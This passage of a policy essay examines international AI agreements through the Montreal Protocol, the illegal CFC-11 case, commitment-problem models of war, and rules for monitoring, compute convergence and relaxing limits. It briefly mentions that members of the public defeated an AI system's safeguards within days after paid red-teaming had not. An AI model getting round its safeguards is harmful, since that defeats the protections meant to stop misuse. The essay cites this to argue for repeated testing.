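The Multilateral Fund has approved more than $4 billion since 1991. It has paid refrigerator and foam factories to change their equipment, trained repair technicians and supported the government offices that run each country's programme. It also agreed to pay producers to close, with $150 million for China's CFC plants and $82 million for India's. These payments came in instalments, which depended on checks that production had fallen on schedule.

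Russia had neither the extra time nor access to the Fund, and it missed the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries. It closed its CFC plants in 2000, after foreign donors agreed to pay for those closures too.

Cheap substitutes probably mattered at least as much as the special terms. In "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), Cass Sunstein used official and academic estimates to compare the two treaties' costs and benefits for the United States. Phasing out CFCs would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country acted. Kyoto would cost about $325 billion and bring benefits of about $12 billion. Given those estimates, American governments could easily accept a ten-year delay for China under the Montreal Protocol, but they found its exemption under Kyoto intolerable.

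Developing countries seem to have joined the Montreal Protocol because of differentiation, not because CFCs had substitutes. China and India stayed out until the parties had agreed to create the Fund, though countries outside the treaty also faced restrictions on trade in CFCs. Substitutes did keep the cost low enough for donors to pay. Frontier AI has no cheap substitute. Access to approved models could replace some of what a country gives up, but not the military or commercial advantage of having the best system.

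### The illegal CFC-11

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported a problem with the phase-out of CFC-11, once a common ingredient in insulating foam. Its concentration in the air had fallen steadily until 2012, when the decline slowed by about half. Somebody was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. There were too few stations to locate the rest.

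Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted operators. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their level before 2013. This was better enforcement than many treaties get, but about five years had passed before anyone published evidence of the problem.

Official reports didn't reveal the illegal CFC-11 production, since illegal producers don't report. Scientists outside the treaty's reporting system detected it because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A secret training run releases nothing comparable. Inspectors would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use, informants and access to buildings, all of which a government can obstruct more easily than atmospheric measurements.

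### Convergence as a planned shift in power

Equal compute might shift power between countries, whereas equal emissions entitlements would mostly shift money. Any countries losing power would know from the schedule when it would happen.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so wasteful that some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate once it is stronger. Even if it promises this sincerely, its declining rival knows that nobody can hold it to the promise, and may attack while still ahead. In Fearon's account, the rival fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not fear a later attack. German leaders worried in this way about Russia's growing army in 1914, though Fearon doubts that these worries alone were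 enough to cause the war.

A small example shows when this happens. Two countries divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes the prize in every remaining period. The declining country would win with probability p now and p − d later, and fighting costs it c in either period. If it fights now, it can expect

2p − c

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize in the first period. In the second, the rival need only match what the declining country could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

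1 + (p − d) − c

The cost c cancels, so the declining country gains by fighting now whenever d is greater than 1 − p.

Suppose p is 0.8, d is 0.3 and c is 0.1 for both countries. Fighting now gives the leader 1.5 and waiting gives it 1.4. Fighting gives the rival only 0.3, so both would prefer a deal worth 1.6 to the leader and 0.4 to the rival. The deal fails because the leader would need 0.6 in the second period, when the rival would have to give it only 0.4.

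For AI, "fighting" could mean sabotage or war, or it could mean leaving the agreement and racing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the more violent possibility. The rule is most worrying when a country has a large lead. At p = 0.8, a drop of more than 0.2 is enough, but an evenly matched country would have to lose more than its entire chance of winning.

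Smaller steps reduce the leader's incentive to fight but may not remove it. In a four-period version of the example, suppose the leader's chance falls by 0.3 in total. If it falls all at once after the first period, fighting at the start gains the leader 0.7. If it falls by 0.1 after each period, the gain shrinks to 0.1, which is still a reason to fight. Steps of 0.06 would remove the incentive, but the leader's chance would then fall by only 0.18 over the four periods, so the schedule has to be slower as well as smoother.

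With steps of 0.1, the leader is tempted to fight only before the first step. Once it has allowed that step, it has less to gain from fighting and fewer periods left to benefit from winning. A convergence schedule may therefore be most likely to fail at the beginning, or when a new government first decides whether to continue it.

Suppose a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two leaders' combined chips. Under the earlier 20-year schedule for equal shares per person, the American chance starts at 82 percent and falls by 2.7 points in the first year. By the same rule, a government would do better to break the schedule at once if it gave equal weight to each of the next eight years or more, and to wait if it looked ahead seven years or fewer. Chips don't decide a contest this simply, but the result suggests that even annual steps could be too large for a patient government to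 keep to the schedule.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. In the two-period example, the rival keeps those savings in the second period. If the leader could claim all of them instead, the threshold would rise from 1 − p to 1 − p + 2c, and at c = 0.1 the leader could accept a drop of up to 0.4. Rules that preserve some of a declining country's influence, such as a lasting veto over safety decisions, might have this effect for as long as its rival respected them. A shared belief that a race would be disastrous for everyone would also have this effect, because it raises c.

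Powell also discusses sudden jumps, as when a small piece of territory contains the only mountain pass. Compute could have a similar jump if a certain number of chips let a country automate most of its AI research. The step that crossed that number would matter more than all the others, and the negotiators might not know in advance which step it was.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can reassure its rival by giving up some of its new strength. Latecomers could do this by accepting an entitlement only to run approved models, which would shift less power to them.

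Freezing unequal shares doesn't guarantee peace either. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan later demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Less warning between equals

Convergence also gives each side less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused, one six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because four-fifths of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

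That warning time shrinks in the model even if nobody cheats, because compute keeps growing during the pause. A secret project launched after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one launched after two years needs 5.7. As the warning time shrinks, countries need more monitoring, which eventually costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, and a two-month delay in responding to an alarm cuts it to 10.9 months.

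A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and in the main example no agreement is possible. An agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two countries also have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then last only if a small lead isn't decisive. If winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts 12.4 months.

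But convergence can also make the agreement last longer, because a follower with a larger stake in the future has more reason to protect it. If the follower expects 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, it also has more to lose from a catastrophe, and the agreement lasts 25.7 months instead of 18.9.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. A constant world stock of chips would also remove the growth that drives the main result, though convergence would still give followers more compute. More troubling, at the start of Gan's example a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the countries are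 willing to pay for.

### When to relax a limit

Most AI treaty proposals describe the restrictions but not how they would end. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements, from nuclear arms control to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for loosening an AI limit by four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate the result. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Sovereignty is how much control the signatories keep over their own affairs, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke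 would give accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a country withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
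| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later decision on the conditions | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The recommendation combines several of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems out of human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

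Finke acknowledges that under a fixed term, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. Any chips that accumulate in the meantime, which Davidson calls dry tinder, would then let them pass the next milestones faster, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds.

### Graduation rules for AI

Finke's criteria for relaxing one limit for everyone also apply to catch-up steps, since each step would relax a limit for one country. By those criteria, safety tests are more accurate than fixed dates but harder to verify.

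Tests can also miss weaknesses. Finke describes an AI system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours, and none of them defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Each scheduled step should therefore depend on repeated tests by different teams and on inspections of the latecomer's data centres. A clean incident record would be a poor substitute, because a rival could cause incidents to hold the latecomer back.

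Duties and permissions could follow different rules. A country could automatically take on full inspection and reporting duties once its compute or its best model passed an agreed level, without the consent that adding a country to Annex I required. It would get permission for larger training runs only after it passed the tests, so inspectors would be in place before it had much capability to conceal.

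The parties would also have to decide what happens when they cannot agree on a test result. If the step fails by default, the leaders can block it by delaying, but letting it go ahead by default may allow an unsafe step. One possible compromise is to lower the leaders' limit whenever they hold up a test that the latecomer is ready to take. This would still narrow the gap, without any country building anything more dangerous. The leaders would dislike this, but they could avoid it by testing on time.

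### Data centres and treaty reviews

All of these decisions would have to keep up with data centre construction. Finke cites Epoch AI's figures for build times, which are far shorter than the usual timetable of environmental treaties.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Fastest completed frontier data-centre facility | About 4 months |
| Fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months |
| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to entry into force | 26 months |
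| Kyoto Protocol, from adoption to entry into force | 7 years |
| Kyoto's second round of targets, from adoption to entry into force | 8 years |

If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would grow about sevenfold in the time the Kigali Amendment took to enter into force. The review conference that Scher and colleagues propose would meet every three years, long enough to build several data centres one after another. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for chemicals it already covers, in which the parties can tighten the schedule at an annual meeting and the change binds everyone six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. An AI agreement would need a procedure at least that fast, and a technical body that could suspend a step in the schedule within days.

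Finke chose the four-month notice period so that if an outsider acquired enough chips to reach the limit and began construction, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a short notice period favours countries that already have the chips. On the October 2025 count, the United States could finish the large training run in the earlier example in about nine days. It could therefore use its advantage almost as soon as the notice expired, while a latecomer still building its data centres would have to finish them first. The stricter exit terms in Scher and colleagues' draft, which include giving up larger clusters, would protect latecomers better, provided that inspectors were still in the country to confirm that the clusters had been given up.
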